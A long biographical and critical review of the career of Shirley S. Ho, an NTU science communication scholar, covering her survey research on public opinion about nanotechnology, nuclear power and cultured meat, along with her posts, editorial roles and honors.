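# Shirley S. Ho: career and research of a science communication scholar at Nanyang Technological University

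## Training at NTU and Wisconsin–Madison, and the approach she learned there

Shirley S. Ho is President's Chair Professor in Communication Studies at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Her field is science communication, the study and practice of how scientific knowledge and controversies reach non-specialists and how non-specialists judge them. She studies public opinion about new technologies such as nanotechnology, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who works on AI for science, is a different person.

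### Education

Ho earned a first-class honors BA in communication studies from NTU in 2002 and became a senior tutor there the following year. In 2004 NTU awarded her a four-year overseas scholarship, and she left for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where she earned an MA in journalism and mass communication in 2005 and a PhD in mass communications, with a minor in educational psychology, in 2008. She kept her NTU post throughout, on study leave. These dates come from her NTU profile, which doesn't list her dissertation title or supervisor.

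Ho credits Dietram Scheufele with mentoring her, though that doesn't necessarily mean he supervised her doctorate. Scheufele is a professor of life sciences communication at Wisconsin and later nominated her for an award. Their joint papers are better evidence of what she learned from him, and several have ties to one research center.

This was the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), which the US National Science Foundation began funding in October 2005 to study the social side of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. Scheufele led its public opinion program with Elizabeth Corley, a public affairs scholar at Arizona State. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* lists Ho among the affiliated graduate researchers at Wisconsin, but under public policy, even though her degrees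 are in journalism and mass communication. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* lists her under the correct field, though by then she had her PhD and was publishing from an NTU address.

By the time of that second report, the center had run two national opinion polls and a poll of leading nanoscientists. In March 2009 Scheufele spoke at a Washington briefing held with the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus. More than 60 people attended, most of them from the public sector. So the group Ho trained in was writing for officials making decisions about nanotechnology, as well as for other academics.

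### The deficit view and the Wisconsin alternative

Many scientists expect people who learn more about science to support it more. Communication scholars call this the deficit model, because it blames public resistance on a lack of knowledge. According to the review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, scholars use the term to criticize people, usually scientists, who make this assumption. The review finds that knowledge has a fairly limited effect on attitudes toward emerging technologies, although the two are sometimes linked. The scholars and the scientists they criticize therefore disagree mostly about how much knowledge matters compared with other influences on people's attitudes.

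Scheufele and Dominique Brossard, another communication scholar at Wisconsin, start from the fact that most people know very little about a new technology and have little reason to learn more. For example, few people read about the toxicity of tiny particles before telling a pollster whether the government should fund nanotechnology research. In their account, people answer by using mental shortcuts, or heuristics, drawn from the outlooks they already held and from recent news coverage.

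A lasting outlook of this sort, such as religious belief or political ideology, is called a value predisposition. People interpret new information through these predispositions, so two people can read the same article about nanotechnology in medicine and form different opinions, because one sees a cure and the other sees scientists meddling with creation. If opinions form this way, giving both readers more facts may do little to bring their views closer.

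Deference to scientific authority, another value predisposition, is the tendency to leave decisions about science to scientists. Brossard developed the original survey questions for it in 2002. A person can trust scientists without deferring to them, although trust and deference are easy to confuse. For example, someone may believe that scientists report honestly on the risks of a new material and still want elected politicians to decide whether to permit it.

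Howell's Wisconsin dissertation, *Science & the Authoritarian* (2019), examined deference much more closely than earlier work had. Howell found that people who score high on the usual deference questions also tend to hold anti-democratic views about who should decide on the social effects of science, including moral questions that science cannot answer. In her data, deference was distinct from both trust and regarding science as authoritative knowledge. But she also found reasons to doubt that the questions capture the whole concept and measure it consistently. This criticism came from inside the group that had built the measure, as Scheufele was her adviser and Brossard was on her committee. It also came a decade after Ho's first papers, whose results on deference deserve some caution wherever they relied on the same questions.

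### The 2010 study of nanotechnology funding

In *Making sense of policy choices*, Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2010) applied the approach to the question of whether the US federal government should fund nanotechnology. They used a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,015 American adults, probably one of the CNS-ASU polls, since all three researchers had ties to the center.

They wanted to explain support for federal funding. As possible explanations, they measured religiosity, deference to scientific authority, use of mass media, factual knowledge of science, trust in scientists, and the risks and benefits that people saw in nanotechnology. They also measured how much people thought about science news after encountering it, which they called elaborative processing, to distinguish those who reflected on the news from those who only came across it.

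Support for funding was lower among highly religious respondents and higher among those high in deference. It also rose with media use and elaborative processing, and was associated with trust in scientists and perceptions of risk and benefit. Factual scientific knowledge had no significant association with support.

The result on knowledge bears most directly on the deficit model. People in this survey who knew more science were not readier to fund nanotechnology, although they should have been if facts drove support. Ho and her co-authors concluded that reflecting on science news may give people a "more sophisticated cognitive structure" for forming opinions than factual knowledge does. If so, anyone trying to inform the public would do better to get people to think about a story than to remember its contents.

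That conclusion rests on a single cross-sectional survey, which questioned each person once and so shows association but not which factor came first. Following science news may make people warmer toward nanotechnology. It is equally possible that people who already like new technology seek out science news, or that a general curiosity about science leads to both the reading and the support. All three would produce the same pattern in the data. A panel survey, which questions the same people at two or more points in time, could at least show whether a change in news use comes before a change in support. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different news stories would be a stronger test still.

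The problem affects some findings more than others. Most religious adults were religious long before they first heard of nanotechnology, so it is hard to believe that their opinions about federal funding for it made them religious. Something else, such as schooling or region, could still influence both religiosity and support for funding. The problem is most serious for perceived benefits, because a respondent with a vaguely good feeling about nanotechnology may report large benefits and support funding for that reason, and then neither answer explains the other. Deference has a different problem, because a person who thinks scientists should make the decisions about science is already close to agreeing that the government should pay for what scientists want to do.

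The null result on knowledge also doesn't rule out an indirect effect. With 1,015 respondents, a simple correlation has to exceed only about 0.06 (1.96 divided by the square root of 1,015) to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, so the survey was large enough to detect quite weak links. But if knowledge makes people see more benefits, and seeing benefits makes them favor funding, an analysis that compares only people who see equal benefits will show little or no link between knowledge and support for funding, even though knowledge indirectly increases that support.

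Averages can also hide the effect of knowledge. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that highly knowledgeable people from different social groups tend to be the most polarized in their opinions on stem cells, nanotechnology, climate change and other subjects. If knowledge raised support in one group and lowered it in another, the national average effect could be near zero even though knowledge mattered a good deal in both. This possibility is evidence against the simpler reading that knowledge makes no difference, but it is at least as damaging to the deficit model as a true zero would be, because it means that more education could widen a disagreement.

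Ho, Scheufele and Corley then asked whether experts also use shortcuts. *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (2011) compared the public with nanotechnology experts and found that the public saw greater risks and smaller benefits, and supported federal funding less. Members of the public drew on their religious beliefs when judging risk, while experts drew on their trust in scientists. Deference, science media use and trust shaped how both groups perceived benefits, though more strongly among the public. The comparison makes the Wisconsin account more persuasive because it suggests that people use shortcuts in general, and not only because they are uninformed.

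### Other work from the Wisconsin years

Ho's publication list at Nanyang Technological University has seven journal articles from 2007 to 2010, and she is first author of five. The earliest of the five, written with Brossard and Scheufele in 2007, covered poll findings on public reactions to global health threats and infectious diseases. That year she was also sixth of seven authors on a paper about political consumerism, or expressing political views through purchases.

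In 2008 Ho, Brossard and Scheufele published a study of attitudes toward embryonic stem cell research. The subject suits their approach well because many religious objections to destroying human embryos for research are explicit, whereas few churches have a position on nanotechnology. The title names value predispositions, mass media use and knowledge as the influences under study. Two years later, the title of the nanotechnology funding paper kept values and media but replaced knowledge with "cognitive processing", which fairly reflects where Ho's interest was heading.

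In her 2008 article with Douglas McLeod, Ho turned to what makes people willing to voice an opinion, face to face or through a computer. This matters to anyone who studies public opinion with surveys, because people may give answers in private that they would not voice in public, and if one side keeps quiet, public debate will misrepresent what the public thinks. She returned to the subject in Singapore in 2012. A third article from 2008, with W. Lee and S. S. Hameed, examined why Muslims take part in religious activities online. It used the theory of planned behavior, which explains people's intentions by their attitudes, the social norms they perceive and how much control they think they have. Ho kept using the theory for years in her work on health and the environment.

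The paper with the widest geographical reach was *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology* (2009), which appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Ho's publication list puts Scheufele first and Ho last of the five authors; the others were Corley and two more of the center's graduate researchers at Wisconsin, Tsung-jen Shih and Kajsa Dalrymple. The paper rests on the idea of a "religious filter", which is more specific than saying that religious people like technology less. Less religious people who see benefits in nanotechnology tend to have a clearly better attitude toward it. Among more religious people the same perception of benefits goes with a much smaller improvement. In the form of an equation:

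attitude = a + b × benefits + c × religiosity + d × (benefits × religiosity)

Each extra unit of perceived benefit changes the attitude by b + d × religiosity. When d is negative, this amount shrinks as religiosity rises, which is the filter effect. A campaign that advertises the benefits of nanotechnology would then persuade religious audiences least. Brossard, Scheufele, Eunkyung Kim and Bruce Lewenstein had already used the idea in the title of their 2008 paper, *Religiosity as a Perceptual Filter*, which is in the online library of Arizona State's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO).

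For the 2009 paper, the five authors combined American surveys with Eurobarometer surveys, the European Union's regular opinion polls. Americans were significantly less likely than people in many European countries to agree that nanotechnology is morally acceptable. Across countries, this moral view was related to the overall level of religiosity, even after the authors controlled for each country's research productivity and its high-school students' science performance. These controls address the deficit-model explanation that countries with more objections simply know less science.

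Unlike a survey of individuals, the comparison uses countries as its units. There are few of them, and a pattern among countries need not hold among the people who live in them. People in a religious country might have moral doubts about nanotechnology for reasons that its secular citizens share. A ranking of countries also doesn't test the filter itself, which concerns how individuals turn perceived benefits into attitudes; the paper relied on earlier surveys for that. Ho later studied whether values shape attitudes in the same way outside the West, in a comparison of the United States and Singapore with Scheufele and Brossard.

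By February 2009, when the *Nature Nanotechnology* paper appeared, Ho was publishing from NTU's Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information (WKWSCI). Her link to the Arizona center continued into 2010, when she contributed to the *Encyclopedia of Nanoscience and Society*, which the center's director, David Guston, edited. She wrote four entries, including one on risk communication and one on Singapore.

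## Posts, editorial work and honors

### Posts at NTU

Ho's study leave ended in December 2008, and she became an assistant professor at WKWSCI in 2009. NTU promoted her to associate professor in 2014 and to full professor in 2020. Most of the dates for her NTU posts come from *Academic Positions*, a list on her own NTU site.

At Wisconsin, Ho was Scheufele's teaching assistant for a course on communication research methods. At NTU she taught public opinion every year from 2009/10 to 2013/14, along with audience research and, for graduate students, quantitative methods. From August 2014 she coordinated her school's part in NTU's undergraduate research scheme. She returned to Wisconsin as a visiting professor for two months in 2015 and spent April 2016 at National Chengchi University in Taiwan.

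Ho was WKWSCI's Assistant Chair (Faculty) in 2016–2017 and its Associate Chair (Faculty) from 2017 to 2019. At most universities, a post like this covers hiring, workloads and promotions for academic staff. Ho's service list at Nanyang Technological University is consistent with this, since it includes two hiring committees in August 2016, one for organizational communication and one for data analytics. In 2017 she also became a cluster director at NTU's energy research institute, where she is responsible for work on sustainable buildings. The job is unusual for a communication scholar, but she was already studying public opinion about energy by then.

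Ho took her first university-wide post in January 2020, when she became Research Director for Arts, Humanities, Education and Social Sciences in the President's Office. Research directors usually coordinate plans and funding bids across departments and seldom have a say in what individual academics study. In 2022 she moved to a more senior post in the same office, Associate Vice President for Humanities, Social Sciences and Research Communication. Research communication, which was new in the title, normally means explaining a university's research to people outside it, so her job now seems to include practicing science communication as well as studying it.

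She has also been President's Chair Professor in Communication Studies since 2022. A named chair is a distinction that a university adds to a professorship, usually without administrative duties. Nanyang Technological University's *About* page for Ho still listed both titles in February 2026, and an undated profile at the Earth Observatory of Singapore, a research institute at NTU, matches it. She probably still held both posts in late 2026, but the latest dated confirmation is from February.

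### Editorial work

Ho's main editorial post was at *Environmental Communication*, the official journal of the International Environmental Communication Association. She joined its editorial board in 2015, was an associate editor from 2016 to 2019 and was editor-in-chief from 2020 to 2023.

An editor-in-chief decides which papers a journal publishes. Reviewers advise but often disagree, and editors can usually reject a paper without sending it to review. When the International Environmental Communication Association advertised in 2015 for an editor to serve the term before Ho's, it said the editor would also recruit associate editors, build an international editorial board, check the quality of reviews and commission special issues on trends in the field. Special issues probably give an editor the most influence over a field, because researchers write papers to fit them.

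The publisher, Taylor & Francis, made the final choice of editor in consultation with the association's search committee. The term was at least three years, and the editor received a stipend and a seat on the association's board. Ho's terms may have differed in detail, but she sat on the board from 2020 to 2022. The association called the journal the flagship of its field, though the field was small. The journal's impact factor for 2014 was 0.817, meaning that its articles from the previous two years averaged less than one citation each that year.

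She was also an associate editor of the *Asian Journal of Communication* from 2014 to 2019 and of the *Oxford Encyclopedia of Climate Change Communication* from 2015 or 2016 (her own pages differ) until 2018. While helping to run her school, she was for a time an associate editor of three publications at once. She has sat on the editorial boards of several other journals, including the *Journal of Communication*, *Risk Analysis* and *Science Communication*.

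Some profiles are out of date. *Shirley S. Ho*, an undated entry on the course-listing site Coursalytics, still lists her as editor-in-chief of *Environmental Communication*. Her page at Nanyang Technological University's energy institute, also titled *Shirley S. Ho*, has "Assoc Prof" above text that gives her current titles. Her service list, which includes dates, is a better guide and shows that her editorship ended in 2023.

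### Associations and advisory panels

The two most important scholarly associations in Ho's career are the U.S.-based Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication (AEJMC) and the International Communication Association (ICA). Members of AEJMC's division for communicating science, health, environment and risk (ComSHER) elected her teaching chair for 2011–2012, chair for professional freedom and responsibility for 2012–2013, vice-head for 2013–2014 and head for 2014–2015. She later won election to AEJMC's standing committee on research and served from 2020 to 2023. For ICA, she mentored graduate students at environmental communication meetings in Prague in 2018 and Washington in 2019.

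Ho's best-documented advisory work was for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government and public on scientific questions. She was one of 15 members of the committee that produced *Addressing Inaccurate and Misleading Information About Biological Threats* (2022). Eight members worked in the United States and seven in Southeast Asia. Scheufele co-chaired the committee with Abhi Veerakumarasivam, a dean at Sunway University in Malaysia.

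The committee studied how scientists can work together to counter false claims about infectious diseases and other biological threats. It focused on a network of scientists in Southeast Asia, although the National Academies consider the findings relevant elsewhere. A companion guide explains how to assess a claim, decide whether to answer it, and then communicate the correction effectively. Deciding whether to answer matters because a public response can spread a false claim to people who had never heard it.

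This was a consensus study, so the whole committee is responsible for the findings. Outside experts reviewed a draft but did not have to endorse its conclusions. This process makes the report more authoritative than a typical paper with 15 authors, but also makes it impossible to tell which parts Ho contributed.

In Singapore, Ho has mostly advised on media and crime prevention. In 2011 she joined the government's advisory committee for English-language programs, and she became its vice chairman in 2019. Her *About* page dates the vice chairmanship from 2011, but the service list separates the two roles. The communications ministry gave her a special recognition award for this work in 2023. She joined the ministry's films advisory committee in 2022 and served on the National Crime Prevention Council from 2016 to 2023.

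None of those three bodies makes policy on nuclear power or self-driving vehicles, so her seats on them are little evidence of whether her research has influenced such policy. Her other public roles were closer to her subject. In 2019 she helped steer the Singapore Science Festival and a student competition about radiation, both for the Science Centre Singapore. In 2023 she chaired an evaluation panel for MISTRA, a Swedish foundation that funds environmental research.

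### Election by peers: the ICA fellowship

Ho became a Fellow of ICA in 2022. Of her honors, this is probably the strongest evidence of her standing among communication scholars. According to the University of Utah's *Kent A. Ono Inducted into the International Communication Association Fellowship*, ICA members nominate candidates, who then need a majority vote of the existing fellows and the approval of the association's board. Eighteen scholars became fellows in 2021, and only 243 had received the honor by then.

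The main criterion for election as an ICA fellow is a documented record of scholarly achievement, according to UC Santa Barbara (2022), whose professor Miriam Metzger was elected in the same year as Ho. Service to ICA and the wider public is secondary, so Ho's editing and committee work may have helped her but should not have been enough without her research. Existing fellows elect the new ones. This keeps the decision away from NTU, which has an interest in praising its own professors, but it may give an advantage to scholars the fellows already know.

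### The Krieghbaum award

AEJMC gave Ho its Hillier Krieghbaum Under-40 Award in 2018. Krieghbaum, a past president of the association, created and funded the prize for young scholars with outstanding records in research, teaching and public service. The award covers a wider range of work than the ICA fellowship, because teaching is one of its main criteria, but it is given earlier in a scholar's career.

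Charles Salmon and Scheufele nominated her. In her announcement at Nanyang Technological University, Ho thanked both for years of mentorship and wrote that AEJMC had never before given the award to a scholar from an Asian university. The announcement lists 37 past winners, one for each year from 1981 to 2017, and none was at an Asian university. Thirty-five were at American universities and two were at the University of Vienna.

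The list also has five winners from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, more than from any other university, including Scheufele, who won in 2010. Ho was the first winner from an Asian university, but she had trained at Wisconsin–Madison. Scheufele's part in this is not unusual, since mentors often nominate their former students. But because he was involved in both the Krieghbaum award and the National Academies committee, they are less independent as signs of her reputation than they look on a CV.

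### Prizes for single articles and papers

Ho's best-known article prize is the 2019 McQuail Award, which she shared with Lee and Lwin. According to Nanyang Technological University's *Honors, Awards & Scholarships*, the Amsterdam School of Communication Research gives it each year to the article that did most to advance communication theory among those published in international journals over the preceding two years. Much of Ho's research, by contrast, applies existing theories to new technologies. Ho, Lee and Lwin also won a 2019 article award from ICA's division on children, adolescents and media.

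Most of her other prizes come from divisions of AEJMC and ICA, where the competition is narrower. ComSHER gave her article awards in 2013, 2018 and 2019, and first place for the best article of 2021, which she wrote with Ou. Her prizes for conference papers, which authors usually present before a journal has accepted them, include first places from ComSHER in 2010 and from AEJMC's mass communication and society division in 2019, and top faculty paper awards from ICA divisions in 2016 and 2021.

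Ho was an officer of ComSHER when the division gave her second places for an article and a paper in 2013. Conference contests generally hide authors' names from the judges, which should limit any advantage, but it is harder to hide who wrote a published article. Prizes from divisions where she held no office, and the McQuail Award in particular, do not raise this concern.

Ho's full honors list is long partly because it mixes very different things, including long-service awards from NTU, a leadership award from the business group CMO Asia, and a note that one of her articles was among the two most accessed in the *International Journal of Public Opinion Research* in 2014. Two of the 2019 entries appear to be the same second-place ComSHER teaching prize under different names. Counting entries would therefore be a poor way to compare her with another scholar.

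### Citation rankings

The Stanford–Elsevier list, often called the World's Top 2% Scientists, selects researchers by a citation score rather than by committee. Its compilers calculate the score from records in Scopus, Elsevier's database of publications. It combines several measures, including total citations and how often the researcher was a sole, first or last author. Researchers qualify if they rank in the top 100,000 by this score or have a percentile rank of 2% or better, according to Flinders University's *Stanford Elsevier World’s Top 2% Scientists list*.

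There are two rankings, and people often confuse them. The career-long ranking uses citations received over a whole working life, which favors older researchers. The single-year ranking uses only citations received in the latest year, so a younger scholar can reach it sooner.

Ho's *About* page places her on the career-long ranking. But Nanyang Technological University's *CoHASS faculty listed in Stanford Elsevier World's Top 2% Scientists List (2024)* includes her among the 18 names on the single-year ranking and not among the 13 on the career-long one. Both could be right if she reached the career-long ranking later. The university's *Celebrating CoHASS Faculty at NTU* reports 14 career-long names for 2025, but the additional name may not be hers, so the career-long claim still rests on her own page.

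The 2026 edition of the World's Top 2% Scientists list covers careers to the end of 2025 and, separately, citations received during 2025, according to *Chula Sees 150% Rise in Researchers Named Among World's Top 2% Scientists* (2026), a Chulalongkorn University press release on newswit. WKWSCI announced on October 20, 2026 that some of its faculty were on the list, but the headline in Nanyang Technological University's *Faculty News and Highlights* gives no names, so it is unclear whether Ho is one of them. A place on the list would reflect how much other researchers cite her work, including those who disagree with it.

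## Research in Singapore on nanotechnology, nuclear power and food

When Ho returned to NTU, most studies of public opinion on nanotechnology came from the United States and Europe. The Wisconsin researchers had found that people filter new information through their religious beliefs, but most religious respondents in their American surveys were Christian. Buddhists and Muslims in Singapore might use religion differently when judging a technology, or not use it at all.

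### The comparison of the United States and Singapore

Liang, Ho, Brossard, Scheufele and four co-authors tested this in 2013. The American sample was 585 adults from an online panel designed to represent the country, who answered in July 2010. In Singapore, interviewers telephoned 719 randomly selected citizens and permanent residents in February 2011, in English, Mandarin or Malay, with a response rate of 27.1%.

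Support for government funding of nanotechnology averaged 6.29 out of 10 in Singapore and 4.46 in the United States. Singaporeans also saw more benefits and fewer risks, and knew more about the subject. Some of the gap may come from the survey method, since people often give more positive answers to an interviewer than on a screen. This effect matters less for the main question of how values and support were linked within each country.

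Americans and Singaporeans were about equally religious, averaging 5.81 and 5.74 out of 10 when asked how much guidance religion gave them in everyday life. Religious respondents were less supportive of funding in the United States but not in Singapore.

In the United States, seeing benefits raised support less among very religious people, which is the filter effect that Ho's earlier work had described. In Singapore, religiosity did not change the effect of perceived benefits, but it did change the effect of perceived risk, which lowered support only among more religious people. Support was strongest among very religious people who saw little risk.

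The authors suggest that American Christians worry about scientists tampering with creation, while Buddhism, Taoism, Islam and Hinduism stress protecting nature. This explanation is plausible, since two of the three survey questions about risk concerned pollution. But the analysis used only a measure of how strongly religion guided people and did not compare members of different faiths. The effects were also small, with standardized coefficients of −0.06 for the American filter and −0.11 for the Singaporean one.

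Deference to scientific authority was associated with greater support for funding in both countries, and Singaporeans scored higher on deference. Familiarity with nanotechnology raised support among less deferential Singaporeans but made little difference among highly deferential ones, who tended to favor funding anyway. The paper's abstract attributes this pattern to Americans, but its results and discussion report it for Singaporeans.

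Two other results fit the Wisconsin account less well. Factual knowledge was linked to support in Singapore, as the deficit model predicts, but not in the United States. Reflecting on the news also predicted support only in Singapore, even though Ho's 2010 study had found the link among Americans. The American ideas were still useful in Singapore, where the same factors explained 29.7% of the variation in support, compared with 45.3% among Americans. Weaker measurement may partly explain the lower figure, because answers to the two deference questions were less closely correlated in Singapore.

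### Presumed media influence and new foods

Ho has also relied heavily on the theory of presumed media influence, which holds that people act on their guesses about how the media sway others. Suppose a shopper notices several news stories about nanoparticles in food. He assumes that other people have noticed them too and become wary as a result. He now sees wariness as the normal view, so he becomes warier himself or avoids buying such food. The coverage can change his behavior even if his guess is wrong and nobody he knows has read it.

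Ho and her co-authors have applied the theory to teenage drinking in rural Thailand, environmentally friendly behavior and panic buying during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best-known application is to nano-enabled food, which contains nanoparticle additives that improve its flavor or nutrition or make it last longer. For *Past debates, fresh impact on nano-enabled food* (2020), Ho, Goh and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people in Singapore. The results generally supported the proposed chain from media attention to attitudes and social norms, and from these to the intention to eat such food.

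They then asked whether the chain worked in the same way for people who already liked or disliked genetically modified (GM) food. According to NTU's *Big concerns about nano-enabled food* (2021), nearly a third of respondents had negative feelings about GM food, over a third were neutral and the rest welcomed it. The links in the chain differed between people who liked GM food and those who disliked it, and people who disliked it were likely to dislike nano-enabled food too. Ho and her co-authors call this a spillover, and she thinks it could extend to other novel foods.

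The word "spillover" implies that the older attitude came first and shaped the newer one. That is likely, since GM food had been in the news for years, but a single survey cannot confirm it. People who distrust all processed food would dislike both products even if neither attitude influenced the other. Ho, Ou and Ong later studied such outlooks directly in *Examining public perceptions of cultivated meat in Singapore*, a survey of 1,031 residents about meat grown from animal cells. They found that people who fear new foods pay more attention to messages about the risks, while people who enjoy new foods pay more attention to the benefits.

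Singapore, which imports most of its food and whose government wants to produce more at home, was the first country to approve the sale of cultured, or cultivated, meat. In *Exploring the general public's and experts' risk and benefit perceptions*, Ho, Ou and Ong (2023) compared the mental models of experts and the public, meaning how they think the technology works and what risks and benefits they see in it. They held four online focus groups between February and April 2022. They split 29 members of the public by generation into three groups, and the fourth group had 11 scientists and academics who worked on cultured meat or related technologies.

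Members of the public and experts both thought that cultured meat could be healthier than ordinary meat, widen people's choice of food and make Singapore's food supply more secure. Both groups worried about its price and its long-term effects on health. They differed most over risks to society. The public expected resistance from some religious and racial communities, particularly Muslims with strict dietary rules, whereas the experts feared that investors would lose money if consumers did not buy it.

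The public also mentioned benefits to animals, land use and the environment. The experts doubted the environmental benefits because they thought there was too little evidence. Some members of the public confused cultured meat with plant-based meat substitutes.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the public considered a broader range of issues than the experts did. This is hard to judge from the design, because three groups talking for two hours each will usually raise more topics than one group. The team also recruited through personal contacts, posters and social media, so the study can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. Ho and her students followed up the religious question with two studies of Muslims' views on whether cultured meat is halal, one of which used the presumed media influence model.

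### Nuclear power and Project PONdER

Ho's largest body of work in Southeast Asia is on nuclear power. None of the countries she studied had a working nuclear power plant, so most people knew about nuclear power mainly from the media. She led Project PONdER, which Singapore's National Research Foundation funded. Breakthrough Institute's *Shirley Ho* describes the project's purpose as finding out how people in Southeast Asia form their views of nuclear energy, to influence policy and research.

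The team began in Singapore with four focus groups of people aged 18 to 69. NTU's *New article in Energy Policy with Looi, Leong, Chuah & Pang* (2018) reports that the generations agreed about risks and costs but differed over the benefits and which information sources they believed. Ho, Leong and colleagues extended the focus groups to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam in *Online, offline, or word-of-mouth?*.

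The foundation also funded a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?*, Ho, Leong and colleagues (2019) asked whether knowledge or values better predict what people think of nuclear power. They narrowed 1,232 search results to 34 studies with 32,938 participants in total. The table gives their main results for public acceptance. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

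| Factor | Correlation with acceptance | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | 0.48 | 0.05 to 0.72 | 7 |
| Perceived costs | −0.45 | −0.76 to 0.03 | 4 |
| Being male | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 13 |
| Perceived risks | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.09 | 16 |
| Knowledge | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.02 | 6 |
| Trust | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 9 |

The published interval for costs is missing a minus sign at its lower end. With the sign restored, the interval includes zero, so the result for costs is less certain than its size suggests.

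Ho and colleagues conclude that value predispositions and other mental shortcuts shape opinion more than knowledge does. The figures clearly count against the deficit model. People who knew more were slightly less accepting of nuclear power, and knowledge was not significantly linked to the benefits or risks they saw. The researchers think the negative link with acceptance may come from how knowledge was measured, because most of the studies tested general science knowledge and few tested knowledge of nuclear power.

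The case for values is weaker. Perceived benefits and costs have the large correlations with acceptance, and the authors count them as shortcuts, but a person who thinks nuclear power is useful and cheap has almost accepted it already. Trust is the only factor in the table that the authors class as a value predisposition, and its correlation with acceptance is about as small as that of knowledge. The table does not include religion or political ideology.

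Trust correlated strongly with perceived benefits, at 0.52. If trust increased acceptance of nuclear power only by making people see benefits, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be about 0.25 (0.52 × 0.48), nearly twice the 0.13 in the table. Each figure comes from a different set of studies, so they may not be consistent with one another. The correlation between trust and acceptance was also higher in Asia (0.20) than in Europe or North America (both 0.10).

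Few of the pooled studies came from Southeast Asia, and the project's surveys helped fill that gap. *Why support nuclear energy?* (Ho and Chuah, 2021) used door-to-door surveys of 1,000 people in each of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. More than half of the respondents in every country opposed developing nuclear energy, according to NTU's *Public support for nuclear energy in Southeast Asia generally low*. Support was 22% in Singapore and ranged from 3% to 39% in the other four countries, a spread too wide to be sampling error.

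Trust, media framing, and perceived risks and benefits were all associated with support for nuclear power. Ho and Chuah also found that trust and these perceptions acted as filters on knowledge, meaning that the link between knowledge and support depended on whom people trusted and what they expected from the technology. The Wisconsin work had applied the same idea to religion. Ho and Chuah suggest that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan may still have been reducing support, but testing this would require comparable surveys from before the accident.

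In *Media attention and institutional trust*, Ho, Jia and He (2025) found that, among 4,501 people in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, those who paid more attention to the media had more trust in scientists and in the businesses that would run nuclear plants. Ho and Tong Jee Goh, a research fellow at her school, have also studied what Singaporeans write about nuclear power online. Commenters often called it a "ticking time bomb", according to AcademicJobs' *NTU Researchers Shed Light on Singaporeans' Nuclear Energy Anxieties*. People who comment online tend to have stronger views than those who don't, so the door-to-door surveys are a better guide to what Singaporeans think.

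Nuclear power has become a more pressing subject in Singapore. International Atomic Energy Agency experts will assess the country's readiness for it from 2027, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), although the government says it has not decided to adopt it. *New white paper on understanding public perspectives around nuclear power*, from IPUR, a National University of Singapore research institute on public understanding of risk, also treats trust as central. It explains that people cannot check nuclear safety for themselves and so depend on their confidence in regulators, operators and government. It is too early to tell whether PONdER will achieve its aim of influencing policy.

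### What makes scientists speak to the public

*Perceived behavioral control as a moderator* (Ho, Goh and Chuah, 2022) examines whether scientists are willing to explain their work. It uses a survey of scientists at Singapore's public universities and research institutes, conducted in July and August 2018. The survey received 706 completed questionnaires from 2,662 invitations, about 27%. The paper reports a response rate of 40.9%, using a standard formula that allows for people who were probably not eligible.

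The survey drew on the theory of planned behavior. Three things predicted willingness to engage the public: a favorable attitude toward doing so (standardized coefficient 0.34), a sense of personal obligation (0.29) and confidence in one's ability to do it (0.19). Colleagues' behavior, the belief that media appearances help a career, and worry about criticism from other scientists and supervisors made no significant difference.

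Confident scientists were more willing to speak in public than unconfident ones, but only among those with an unfavorable attitude toward doing so. This suggests that communication training would most help scientists who dislike speaking in public, though they are also the least likely to sign up for it. The effect was small, as all combinations of factors like this one together added only 1.5 percentage points to the 55.1% of variation that the model explained. The survey measured what scientists said they would do in the next 12 months, and many people who are willing to give a talk never give one.

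### Climate change

Ho began publishing on climate change communication in Singapore well before her current projects. In 2014, she and Benjamin Detenber, Sonny Rosenthal and E. W. J. Lee studied what leads people to look for information about climate change. She and X. D. Yang later examined how people learn about it and whether following the news makes them overestimate their knowledge.

She now leads the Sustainable Societies theme of the Climate Transformation Programme, a multidisciplinary project to find climate solutions for Southeast Asia. Singapore's Ministry of Education funds the programme. An advertisement on Nanyang Technological University's site for doctoral students starting in 2026 lists longitudinal surveys, field experiments and sentiment analysis among the methods, and another vacancy is for a virtual reality experiment. Longitudinal surveys and experiments would be an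 advance on the one-off surveys behind much of her earlier work.

The NTU profile also lists a project that uses virtual reality stories to encourage secondary school students to recycle plastic, and another, funded by the National Research Foundation, on how the public can adapt to infectious diseases linked to the environment.

### Collaborators

Ho's co-authors changed as her work moved to Asia. NTU's *Peer Reviewed Journal Articles*, which runs to 2024, lists no articles she wrote with Elizabeth Corley after their 2011 nanotechnology papers, and none with Scheufele or Brossard after the 2013 comparison.

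At NTU, Ho and May Lwin have written more than a dozen articles together, mostly about young people's health and their use of social media, including cyberbullying and privacy. Detenber worked with her on attitudes toward homosexuality in Singapore and on climate change. Edson Tandoc worked on the nuclear meta-analysis and on later studies of how fact-checking affects the risks people see in nuclear power and how environmental groups communicate about energy.

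Her main American collaborator since then has been K. Viswanath, a professor of health communication at Harvard. He co-authored the nano-enabled food study, which received funding from a joint NTU–Harvard program on sustainable nanotechnology. Ho and her colleagues also compared how knowledge of nanotechnology varies between social groups in the United States and Singapore.

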